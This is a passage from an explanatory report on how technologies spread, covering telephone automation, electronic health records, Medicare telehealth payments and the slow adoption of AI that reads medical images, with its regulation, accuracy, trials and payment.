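The order in which cities converted fits this well. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly converted. The share was 79% for cities ranked 51 to 100, 31% for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest. Santa Catalina had about 2,000 inhabitants when it finally converted. Cities where more young women had jobs did not convert sooner, so a general shortage of workers does not explain the pattern.

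The quadratic formula probably exaggerates the advantage of size, since people do not call everyone they could. Across the industry nationally, the number of telephones rose fivefold between 1902 and 1917, before AT&T had installed any dial service, while employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. Operators' work in the biggest cities may still have grown more complex, which a national average would not show. Even if savings rose only in proportion to the number of calls, a fixed installation cost would have led companies to automate large exchanges first.

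Monopoly and regulation seem unlikely to explain the delay. American regulators set prices according to the return on capital, which gave AT&T a reason to buy equipment. Conversion was also slow where state-owned postal services ran the telephones, taking from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. The Depression and the Second World War each slowed conversion for only a few years.

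Although the changeover was long, operators who were in the job when it came were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation*. Later generations of young women were as likely to have jobs as before, because clerical and service work grew.

### The productivity J-curve

Rearranging a factory or teaching a city's telephone users to dial is complementary investment, the spending a new technology needs before it becomes profitable. Company accounts and national statistics record little of this spending as investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* how this distorts measured productivity.

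A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop producing to redesign the work around a new machine. From year 4, all 100 produce again and together make 115 units a year. For simplicity, the example leaves out the cost of the machine.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers reorganising | Units made | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the reorganisation |
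|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps, which gives the curve its J shape. In years 2 and 3 the statistics understate productivity because they leave out the new way of working that the ten employees are creating. From year 4 they overstate it, because the firm is using an asset that isn't counted as an input. If the use of that asset is worth five workers a year, the firm really has inputs of 105, and its TFP is about 1.10 instead of 1.15. The firm gives up 20 units during the change and recovers them in 16 months.

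A dip in productivity may therefore mean that a firm is investing, but a firm that has bought a useless machine also shows a dip, and only a later gain distinguishes the two cases. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers to look for both the dip and the later gain. Firms that used AI lost productivity in the short run, and older businesses lost the most. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, although this comparison covers only those that survived. The data end in 2021, before generative AI reached most workplaces.

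In July 2026 Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs applied the same idea to the spread of computers through whole industries (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). Investment in computing and communications equipment slightly reduced productivity for four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. Each dollar of hardware required at least $1.70 of spending on software, data systems and reorganisation. Industries that invested most heavily in redesigning work benefited more than the earliest buyers or the biggest spenders on equipment.

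Peng finds that spending on AI hardware is rising faster than spending on computing equipment did at the same stage, while spending on reorganising work seems to be growing more slowly than it did in the 1990s. Official statistics may miss some of this reorganisation spending. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey implies about $280 billion of AI-related spending on such intangible assets in 2026.

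Spending on reorganisation around computers took off only in the mid-1990s, more than a decade after the personal computer went on sale in 1981, and firms had hardly begun to reorganise by 1985. ChatGPT was less than four years old when Peng wrote, so firms using AI look late in reorganising only if they are compared with firms using computers in the 1990s.

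## Electronic health records and remote medical visits

A factory owner in the 1920s could decide alone whether an electric motor was worth its price, but a hospital's income depends on what insurers agree to pay for. A digital system that saves an insurer money, for instance by preventing a repeated scan, may therefore earn the hospital nothing. Medicare, the federal insurer of people aged 65 and over and of some disabled people, is the largest single buyer of health care in the United States. In 2009 Congress offered hospitals and doctors public money for using electronic health records, and most hospitals installed them within a few years of the first payments. In 2020 Medicare began to pay for remote visits to patients at home, and these visits spread within weeks.

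### The HITECH Act

An electronic health record is a digital version of a patient's paper chart, with diagnoses, test results, medications and clinicians' notes. Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2012) report in *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* that by 2009, 75 to 85% of American hospitals had each of the older components, such as a database that combined a patient's results. Fewer than 25% had the newer ones, in which doctors entered their own orders and notes.

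The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that a typical urban hospital would pay $3 million to $9 million to install an electronic health record system and $700,000 to $1.35 million a year to maintain it. An office-based doctor would pay $25,000 to $45,000 up front, then $3,000 to $9,000 a year.

Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in 2009 to subsidise these costs, and payments began in 2011. According to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a doctor could receive up to $44,000 over five years, but only those who joined by 2012 could get the full amount. Doctors who treated enough patients on Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance for people with low incomes, could instead choose payments of up to $63,750 over six years.

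CMS's *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Medicare Incentive Payments* (2018) lists $24.8 billion in Medicare payments by August 2018, and the companion CMS table for Medicaid (2018) adds $13.1 billion. Hospitals received $21.8 billion of the $37.9 billion total. CMS (2016) counted just over 4,800 eligible hospitals, so the average was about $4.5 million each. That would have covered the full cost of the cheapest installations and half the cost of the most expensive, with nothing left for upkeep. In the threshold model, such a subsidy has the same effect as a lower system price.

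The government followed these payments with penalties. From October 2014, hospitals that did not meet its standard for using electronic records lost part of the yearly rise in Medicare's rates, and doctors faced cuts from 2015. Hospitals that miss the standard still lose three-quarters of the yearly rise, according to the Quality Reporting Center (2026). If Medicare raised its rates by 3%, such a hospital would get a rise of only 0.75%. A hospital that earns $50 million a year from Medicare inpatients would therefore lose about $1.1 million, roughly what a typical urban hospital spends each year on maintaining its records.

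ONC, the federal office for health information technology, combines two national surveys into the following series, which it last updated in June 2026.

| Year | Hospitals with an electronic record | Office doctors with an electronic record |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 17% |
| 2010 | 16% | 28% |
| 2012 | 44% | 40% |
| 2014 | 76% | 51% |
| 2016 | 88% | 77% |
| 2018 | 98% | 82% |
| 2024 | over 99% | 91% |

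The early figures are low partly because ONC counted only hospitals whose main site had a full set of functions, including doctors' notes, medication orders and laboratory results. Later figures count government-certified systems. This change hardly matters for hospitals, since the two measures had converged by 2018. For doctors, the measure changed between 2014 and 2016, which probably explains part of the jump from 51% to 77%.

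Hospitals took about eight years to go from 10% to 90% adoption of electronic health records, compared with 34 years for tractor ownership on farms. Some of this growth would have happened without the HITECH Act's payments. A logistic curve fitted to the figures for 2008 and 2010, before any payments, has a growth rate of 0.33 a year and would have reached 41% in 2014 and 90% in late 2021. Hospitals reached 76% in 2014 and passed 90% between 2016 and 2018, so on this estimate the act brought adoption forward by about five years. The estimate is rough because the curve is fitted to only two points. If some hospitals bought systems in 2010 because they knew payments were coming, the true effect was larger.

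Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha had a better comparison group, because psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals could not claim the payments for adopting electronic records. They followed 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Before the payments, the share with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year among eligible hospitals and 0.1 among ineligible ones. Afterwards, it rose by 14.2 and 3.3 points a year. The yearly gain therefore increased by 11.0 points for eligible hospitals and 3.2 for ineligible ones, so the effect of the payments was about 8 points a year.

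This calculation assumes that both groups would have sped up equally without the money. That is doubtful because the eligible hospitals were further along their S-curve, where growth steepens by itself, and because rehabilitation hospitals have different needs from general ones. The logistic estimate accounts for the steepening and still leaves a gap of 35 points by 2014, or nearly 9 points a year, so the money clearly sped up installation. Adler-Milstein was less certain that the $21 billion hospitals received was good value. She thought it might not feel well spent in 2017 but would a decade later, as hospitals improved their systems.

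### Owning a record system and benefiting from it

Of the $13.1 billion that Medicaid paid under the programme, $7.2 billion was for adopting, installing or upgrading an electronic health record system, before recipients had to show that they used it. Other payments went to hospitals and doctors who met the "meaningful use" standard, which set minimum levels for tasks such as recording patient data and reporting on quality. Vendors had to pass tests before they could sell a certified product. According to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, a January 2026 study, the programme's checks on systems after installation were never effective.

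Records take up a large part of doctors' working time. In a study published in 2016, the physician Christine Sinsky and her colleagues observed 57 American doctors in four specialties for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27% of the office day face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work. Those who kept diaries also reported one to two hours of work at night. Doctors also wrote notes and filled in forms before records were electronic, so the study doesn't measure how much time the new systems added. The amount of time doctors spend on this work helps explain why hospitals are now interested in AI scribes.

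NHS England's *Preparing the NHS for digital-by-default* cites evidence that regular training frees 50 to 60 minutes of clinical time a week. In its 2024 survey of hospital staff, 44% had received no further training on their record system since joining their organisation.

A record is also less useful if the next hospital can't open it. Dranove and colleagues point out that many vendors sold systems that did not easily exchange data. In the American Hospital Association's survey for 2023, only 43% of hospitals routinely sent records to outside organisations and also searched for, received and integrated records from them.

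Hospitals can also lack links between their own systems. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* (Snowdon, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) cites a sample in which 74% of American hospitals scored 0 on a digital maturity scale from 0 to 7. A hospital scores 0 until it has connected its laboratory, pharmacy, imaging and cardiology systems to the patient record. This version of the scale dates from 2018, when ONC already counted 98% of hospitals as having electronic records. The scale is strict, because a hospital missing one link scores the same as one that uses paper records. Hospitals rate themselves online. In the paper's own data, from 2018 and 2019, hospitals whose patients came from the most deprived areas were 5.9 percentage points more likely than others to score 0.

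Supporters of the subsidy had expected large savings. A widely cited 2005 RAND Corporation study estimated that widespread use of electronic records could cut American health spending by as much as $81 billion a year. Dranove and colleagues tested a narrower claim, that records reduce a hospital's own operating costs. Using data on thousands of hospitals from 1996 to 2009, they compared each hospital's costs before and after it adopted records, controlling for other changes.

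After hospitals adopted electronic health records, their costs did not fall on average, and in many of the estimates they rose slightly. In areas where local industry used a lot of information technology, so that skilled staff and consultants were easy to hire, costs three years after adoption were 3.4% below their old level for basic systems and 2.2% below it for advanced ones, though the second figure is only marginally significant. Elsewhere, costs rose by up to 4% and were still higher after six years. For a hospital that spends $200 million a year, the two outcomes differ by as much as $15 million a year.

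The path in the favourable areas resembles the productivity J-curve. Dranove and colleagues argue that hospitals have to adapt their procedures to the software, which takes skills that some places lack. Hospitals that already employed programmers and used a lot of software avoided much of the initial rise in costs that came with advanced systems. Hospitals without that experience caught up fairly quickly, perhaps by hiring people who had it.

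These hospitals chose to adopt before the subsidies began, so the results are hard to apply to hospitals that bought systems because of HITECH. Hospitals that needed a subsidy probably had less expertise available, so their savings were likely smaller. Costs may also have been changing differently in the two kinds of area for other reasons, although the results held up when Dranove and colleagues predicted adoption from a hospital's distance to record vendors.

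Later evidence fits that guess. Studies summarised in *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* found that meeting the HITECH standard changed neither a hospital's spending per patient nor its operating margin. The evidence that electronic records make care safer is stronger, but most of it compares hospitals with full systems to hospitals with little or nothing. Older studies of cost and quality conflict. *Association of Electronic Health Records With Cost Savings in a National Sample* reports lower costs, fewer complications and fewer deaths in Texas hospitals with electronic records, while a study in California found higher costs and more complications, but fewer deaths from some conditions.

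### England's National Programme for IT

The English government tried to buy electronic record systems for hospitals itself. Most hospitals in England belong to the NHS, which runs them through local organisations called trusts. In 2002 the government launched the National Programme for IT, and in 2003–04 the Department of Health awarded five ten-year contracts, worth about £5 billion in total, to Accenture, BT, CSC and Fujitsu. According to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the plan was for each company to supply whole regions, for every trust to have a system by the end of 2007, and for the systems to be complete by 2010.

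Two of the four suppliers soon left. Accenture set aside $450 million for expected losses and handed its regions to CSC. The Department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008 after they failed to agree on who should pay for changes that Fujitsu called new requirements. According to a National Audit Office table, 19 acute trusts (those that run general hospitals) had a system by March 2011. The original contracts covered 171, and the Department had since cut the number to 122. The count of 19 is uncertain because the table lists 4 acute systems in the north, Midlands and east but the report's text gives 10, and the auditors complained that figures from the Department and its suppliers did not match.

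The contracts sensibly withheld payment for a system until the trust confirmed that it worked. The main problem was that hospitals worked in different ways. The Department told Parliament that suppliers had to adapt the software to individual trusts far more than planned. CSC was also still developing its Lorenzo system while under contract to install it.

Cutting back the NHS's National Programme for IT saved little money. In London, the Department of Health dropped the systems for 1,243 family doctors' practices, the ambulance service and about half of the acute trusts, yet the contract fell by only £73 million from £1,021 million. The Department had promised CSC that at least 160 trusts would be available to take its Lorenzo records system, but could not find enough willing trusts, which weakened its position when CSC fell behind. By 2013 it expected just 22 trusts to take the system,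 at a cost of £572 million, or £26 million each, according to UK Parliament's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013).

Some national systems were delivered, mostly those that did the same job everywhere. By 2011 the NHS had its broadband network and a system for sharing X-rays, and the Department of Health reported that the share of X-rays interpreted within 48 hours had risen from 40% to 75%. The electronic booking service was also ready in 97% of acute trusts, but doctors used it for only 52% of first outpatient referrals, when the Department had expected 90%.

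In August 2011 Margaret Hodge, chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees public spending, called the NHS National Programme for IT's attempt at a one-size-fits-all system unworkable (UK Parliament, *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS*, 2011). The next month the government announced that it would split the programme into its separate parts. The National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* (2013) put the programme's costs to March 2012 at £7.3 billion and its estimated benefits at £3.7 billion. The Department of Health forecast eventual benefits of £10.7 billion against costs of £9.8 billion, but two-thirds of those benefits had yet to appear, and the forecast left out the future costs of the Lorenzo records system.

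American hospitals chose their own systems from certified products, while English trusts had to wait for the systems the Department had ordered. This probably explains much of the gap in speed, although American hospitals also started with more of the components in place. English trusts later chose their own systems with national funding. NHS England's *Data, Digital and Technology Transformation* (2025) reports that 90% of trusts had an electronic health record system by December 2023, about seven years after American hospitals reached the same share.

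Healthcare providers have again installed digital systems faster than they have put them to full use. In NHS England's 2025 assessment, 93% of trusts had an electronic record system, but only 30% had data flowing fully in both directions between systems. In August 2026, BMJ Group's *A paper-free NHS remains a distant reality, suggests BMJ analysis* reported the results of freedom of information requests that the medical journal The BMJ had sent to English trusts. Only 39 of 184 trusts kept clinical notes entirely without paper, and 45 prescribed entirely electronically. Of the 156 that named their software, 49 used two or more programs for patient notes, and one used six. Salford Royal, a hospital near Manchester, began to move its notes off paper in 2000 and has not finished.

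NHS England finds that large acute hospital trusts in the top quarter for digital maturity are 8% more productive than those in the bottom quarter, and their patients' stays are 4% shorter. A well-managed trust is likely to be good at both running wards and installing software, so the comparison doesn't show how much of these differences comes from the software.

### Medicare and the remote visit

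Lack of payment was the main obstacle to remote visits in early 2020. Doctors and patients already had telephones, and most could make video calls. But with a few exceptions, Medicare paid for a remote visit only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic or hospital to take the call. In February 2020, remote visits made up 0.1% of Medicare's primary care visits, according to the US health department.

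In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, Medicare began to pay for remote visits with patients anywhere in the country, including at home. It paid the same rate as for an office visit (payment parity), and soon did the same for many audio-only calls. Medicare also stopped requiring doctors to hold a licence in the patient's state, but state licensing rules still applied, so many states had to relax theirs as well.

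By April 2020, 43.5% of Medicare's primary care visits were remote, after the share had doubled about once a week. The number of people in traditional Medicare who had a remote visit rose from about 13,000 in a typical week before the pandemic to nearly 1.7 million in the last week of April. Medicare paid for 52.7 million remote visits in 2020, compared with about 840,000 in 2019.

Patients were also afraid of waiting rooms and many clinics had closed, so part of the rise in the remote share of visits came from a collapse in office visits. The following years are a better guide to the effect of payment alone, because Medicare kept the main waivers while the emergency faded. Nearly half of the people who used Medicare services had a remote visit in the second quarter of 2020, but only about 13% did in the last quarter of 2023. The old rules had kept remote visits close to zero, and without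 them use settled far above that level, though at barely a quarter of the peak.

The new level of remote visits depends on the kind of care. In 2020 about a third of Medicare visits to mental health specialists were remote, compared with 8% for primary care providers and 3% for other specialists. Psychiatrists can do most of their work by talking, while orthopaedic surgeons need to physically examine patients.

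Payment could work this fast because a remote visit left most of the work unchanged. The same doctor saw the patient for about as long and wrote the same note afterwards. An electronic record system, by contrast, changes how every doctor, nurse and pharmacist in a hospital records and looks up information, and much of its value depends on links to other departments and hospitals. HITECH's payments could cover the price of the software, but hospitals still had to reorganise their work, and in many places costs had not fallen six years after installation.

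Congress has repeatedly extended most of the Medicare waivers, often for short periods, instead of making them permanent. They expired on 30 January 2026, but a spending law signed a few days later restored them retroactively and extended them to 31 December 2027, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. According to *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities Extended Through December 2027*, by the law firm Pullman & Comley, patients can be anywhere in the country, many services can take place by telephone alone, more kinds of practitioner can bill Medicare, and mental health patients do not need a first visit in person.

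The new date no longer coincides with a government funding deadline, so another accidental lapse is less likely, according to ASHA (2026), the association of American speech and hearing professionals. Medicare permanently covers remote mental health care at home, but it has only suspended its rule requiring in-person visits. The proposed CONNECT for Health Act would make the other waivers permanent. Unless it passes or Congress extends the waivers again, Medicare will return to its rural rules for most care in January 2028. A clinic deciding in December 2026 whether to give up office space or hire staff for remote visits can therefore count on about thirteen months of payment.

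## AI that reads medical images

Medicare was able to make remote visits common within weeks because the doctor's work stayed almost the same. Software that reads medical images could change who does the work, and it has spread much more slowly. Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT and MRI scans and similar images, usually on a screen. Researchers can easily train and test AI on such images, so radiology became the standard example of a profession highly exposed to AI.

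### Hinton's forecast and the number of radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to The New Republic, he thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, but allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

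Gans separates the prediction from the advice, which was poor. Radiology training in the United States takes five or six years, so a doctor who began in 2016 finished in about 2021 or 2022, when hospitals were short of radiologists. The American College of Radiology reports that the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. According to HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055*, 37,482 were enrolled with Medicare in 2023.

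Pay and vacancies in radiology are high. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026). A recruiting platform counted 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, about one for every five radiologists enrolled with Medicare, though some jobs may be listed twice. Hospitals offered 1,241 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them (Synthesis Health, *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?*, 2026).

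These figures are weaker evidence against the prediction. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and the share leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, so hospitals would have needed more radiologists even if software had read many scans well. Hinton said in 2025 that his prediction was only about analyzing images. Since he made it, software has matched or beaten doctors on some narrow tasks.

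Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites an estimate that 48% of American radiologists used AI in 2024, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those piloting or deploying such tools reported a high degree of success.

### Permission to sell

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates image-reading software as a medical device. Most makers seek 510(k) clearance, for which they show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They can often do this with stored images, without a trial in patients. If no similar product exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can request a De Novo review, in which the FDA judges the new type of device on its own evidence. Makers of similar products can then cite that device as their comparison. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the strictest of the three procedures.

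The FDA also requires more of software that works without a doctor than of software that assists one. An assistive tool has to perform as well as tools already on sale. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that the tool will reject images it can't read reliably, such as blurry ones or those from an unusual scanner. According to Works in Progress, the bar is higher because, without a doctor checking, a hidden defect could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

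In the European Union, a maker needs a CE mark, which allows it to sell the device in every member state. The EU has no central agency that does the FDA's job. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, makers of most diagnostic software must submit their evidence and quality controls to a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has designated to inspect them.

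The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in its 4 September 2026 update, and about 1,230 of them (76%) were for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list had just over 500 entries in 2023. An entry records permission to sell, and an improved version of an old product can add one, so the tripling is weak evidence of how much hospitals use the devices.

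### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best before the patient notices any loss of sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Fewer than two-thirds of American adults with the disease get them as often as doctors recommend.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, through De Novo review. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. A nurse or assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The FDA limited its use to adults not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. If glare or poor focus spoils the photographs, the software must stop and refer the patient.

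According to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, the trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 patients in primary care to test whether the software could detect retinopathy that was more than mild. The software flagged 87.2% of patients with retinopathy this severe (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity).

If a clinic screened 1,000 patients and 12% had disease that needed a referral, as in English screening, the software would flag 105 of those 120 patients and miss 15. It would also flag about 82 of the other 880, so 44% of its referrals would be unnecessary. That may still be a good result if many of the 120 would otherwise have had no examination. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, every patient offered AI screening at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye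 specialist.

American insurers had no billing code for the service until January 2021, almost three years after the authorisation. Medicare's regional contractors then set different prices. Several paid $54.51, but the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio declined to match that price, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code*.

Use of the new code hardly grew between 2021 and 2023, in contrast to the surge in remote visits. Modern Retina's *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* describes an analysis of records from almost 5 million patients with diabetes at 62 American healthcare organisations. Doctors used the code 58 times per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 times in 2023. Over the same two years, use of older remote methods, in which a person reads the photographs, rose by 185%. The organisations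 were not a representative sample, and the records may miss small clinics and patients screened elsewhere.

Countries with a central screening programme could fit the software into an existing process. Scotland adopted automated sorting of eye photographs in 2011, with older software, and Singapore has deployed SELENA+ nationally. In both countries, people still grade the images that the software flags. England screens 2.2 million people a year and has tested such systems at length, but Retinal Physician finds no widespread use in Europe's national and regional schemes outside Scotland's. The expected saving in England is £8 million to £10 million a year, or about £4 per person screened, which gives managers little reason to adopt the software quickly.

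### How often insurers receive a bill for AI

Insurance claims measure use better than the FDA's list does. Wu, Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023, mostly from private health plans, and found 16 AI procedures with their own billing codes (*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, NEJM AI, 2023).

The counts for all 16 procedures add up to about 91,500 claims, or 8 in every million. HeartFlow's analysis of heart scans accounted for 67,306 of these, and eye screening for 15,097. Twelve procedures had fewer than 1,000 claims each. Many codes were only about a year old, which partly explains the small numbers. Use was more common in wealthy areas, in cities and near academic hospitals.

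These counts leave out much of the AI use in radiology. When software helps a radiologist read a chest scan, the hospital usually bills under the scan's usual code and files no separate claim for the AI. The claims therefore measure how often someone paid for AI as a separate service.

Three newer analyses share this limitation. *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* (Morton) covers services that radiologists billed to Medicare. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers privately insured adults. The most recent figures come from *AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Pajerowski, 2026), an analysis by Serif Health, which sells data on medical prices.

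| Source | What it counts | First figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton | AI services billed to Medicare by radiologists | 1,507 (2018) | 53,586 (2023) |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI services for privately insured adults | 335 (2018) | 6,939 (2023) |
| Pajerowski | Patients per month in a national sample of claims | 6,300 (January 2024) | almost 17,000 (December 2025) |

Use of these services is growing fast from a very low base. Only 8,272 of the 16 million adults in Zhang and colleagues' data, about one in 1,900, received any of them in six years. Three-quarters of the services were the heart-scan analysis. This early in an S-curve, growth rates can't be used to predict where adoption will level off.

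In Pajerowski's figures, the number of patients rose 2.7-fold in 23 months, while the number of doctors and organisations billing for them rose only from 827 to a peak of 1,161. Most of the growth therefore came from existing users treating more patients, although insurers also added new codes during the period. The sample of claims is incomplete, so the true number of users is higher than 1,161, but it is probably far below the more than 200,000 organisations that already had contracts letting them bill for at least one of the services.

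### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The strongest evidence that image-reading AI can improve routine care comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, the software sent mammograms it rated lower-risk to one radiologist and higher-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

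*AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&health, 2026) reports interim trial results in which radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Double reading of 100 mammograms takes 200 readings, so a 44% cut leaves 112. Roughly 88 of every 100 women therefore had one reader and 12 had two. At least one radiologist still read every image, so the trial did not test AI on its own.

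A screening programme can find more cancers without improving, because radiologists might find more harmless ones and still miss dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening, after the screening missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93.

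The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if the interval excluded an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction, but the interval also includes no change and increases of up to 18%.

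Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI group had no more false alarms. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In such a trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Working backwards from the percentages gives about 338 cancers found with AI and 262 without.

Radiologists using AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Radiologists would probably have found many of the others at a later screening, and finding them earlier may help those women. Some might never have caused harm, but finding them still raises the trial's measure of sensitivity. Results from later screening rounds would help show how many cancers fall into each group. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48), though the researchers report this only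 as a descriptive result.

Hospitals that read every mammogram twice can use this result to drop the second reading for most women. American hospitals gain less. One radiologist normally reads each mammogram there, so sorting patients into single and double reading would save nothing.

Some health services did not wait for the final result of the MASAI trial. Denmark's Capital Region began using AI to sort screening mammograms in November 2021, and in February 2025 the British government announced its own trial, EDITH, with plans to include nearly 700,000 women. Trials of this kind slow the spread of software because follow-up takes years, however good the software is. MASAI began recruiting in April 2021 and had to follow women for two years after screening, so its main result appeared nearly five years later, when the version it had tested was already old.

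### Accuracy at a new hospital

A model that works at one hospital may do worse at another that uses different scanners and sees different patients. Works in Progress reports performance drops of up to 20 percentage points. Of the devices the FDA authorised in 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. Makers also tend to train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which are the cases doctors find easiest. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the scan.

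Researchers ran eight CE-marked AI systems on the same 201,438 visits from England's eye-screening programme. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of the most dangerous form of retinopathy, compared with 96.4% for human graders. But they also flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of visits at which the patient had no sign of disease, depending on the system. Across the whole English programme, the best system would take 77% of visits off the graders' list and the worst only 26%.

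A hospital can't infer this difference from the CE mark, so it has to test the software on its own patients before using it. This testing is part of the integration cost, and a small hospital pays almost as much for it as a large one. A national programme can run one test for all hospitals.

Accuracy can also change once doctors rely on the software. In a 2004 experiment, breast specialists who saw prompts from an older program identified barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Some seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean that the film was clear. MASAI is better evidence about current systems because radiologists in that trial worked with AI in real screening, and they still found more cancers.

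### Liability and payment

American malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed and signed. They fear that one faulty program could harm many patients and lead to many payouts at once. Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, dealt with this by taking on the liability itself if the clinic follows the conditions of the FDA's authorisation. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. Such an arrangement is easier to offer for a program that answers one question about one kind of photograph than for one that reads every scan in a hospital.

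Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology scan only if a doctor makes the final reading. Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospitals, has argued that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", citing savings and good results in breast screening. *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion article in AuntMinnie, replies that replacement would move the risk to patients. Katz is right that law and insurance would block the change even if the software were ready. But a trial that removed only the second radiologist doesn't show what would happen if a hospital removed the first as well.

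Payment for the AI itself is unreliable. Medicare denied 36,572 (68%) of the 53,586 AI services that radiologists billed to it in 2023. The data do not include the reasons. HeartFlow's heart-scan analysis made up 91% of such services that Medicare paid for between 2018 and 2023. It has its own billing code and earned $930 a scan at the rate set in 2021. A program that only helps a radiologist read faster usually earns no fee, so the hospital has to recover the program's price from the time saved.

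In the threshold model, the fee affects eye screening by determining how many patients a clinic must examine to break even. Suppose a camera, its upkeep and staff training cost a clinic $10,000 a year, and each examination costs another $25 in software fees and staff time. Wu and colleagues give a Medicare rate of $45.36, which leaves about $20 per examination, so the clinic would break even at about 490 examinations a year. They also found a median rate of $127.81 in one private insurer's contracts, which would lower the break-even point to about 97. A clinic that examines 300 patients a year would lose about $3,900 if Medicare covered them all, but would cover its costs if one in six had the private insurance.

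A generous fee can also spread software that doesn't help. The FDA approved early computer aids for reading mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with the software. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. A study of 43 clinics found that those using the software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying the extra fee in 2018.

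### Fitting the software into a radiologist's day

Works in Progress described the market in September 2025 as hundreds of separate tools, most of which could detect only one finding in one type of image. A radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover an ordinary day. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer accounted for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American scans. Models that cover many findings should reduce this problem, though each wider use needs new evidence and a new authorisation.

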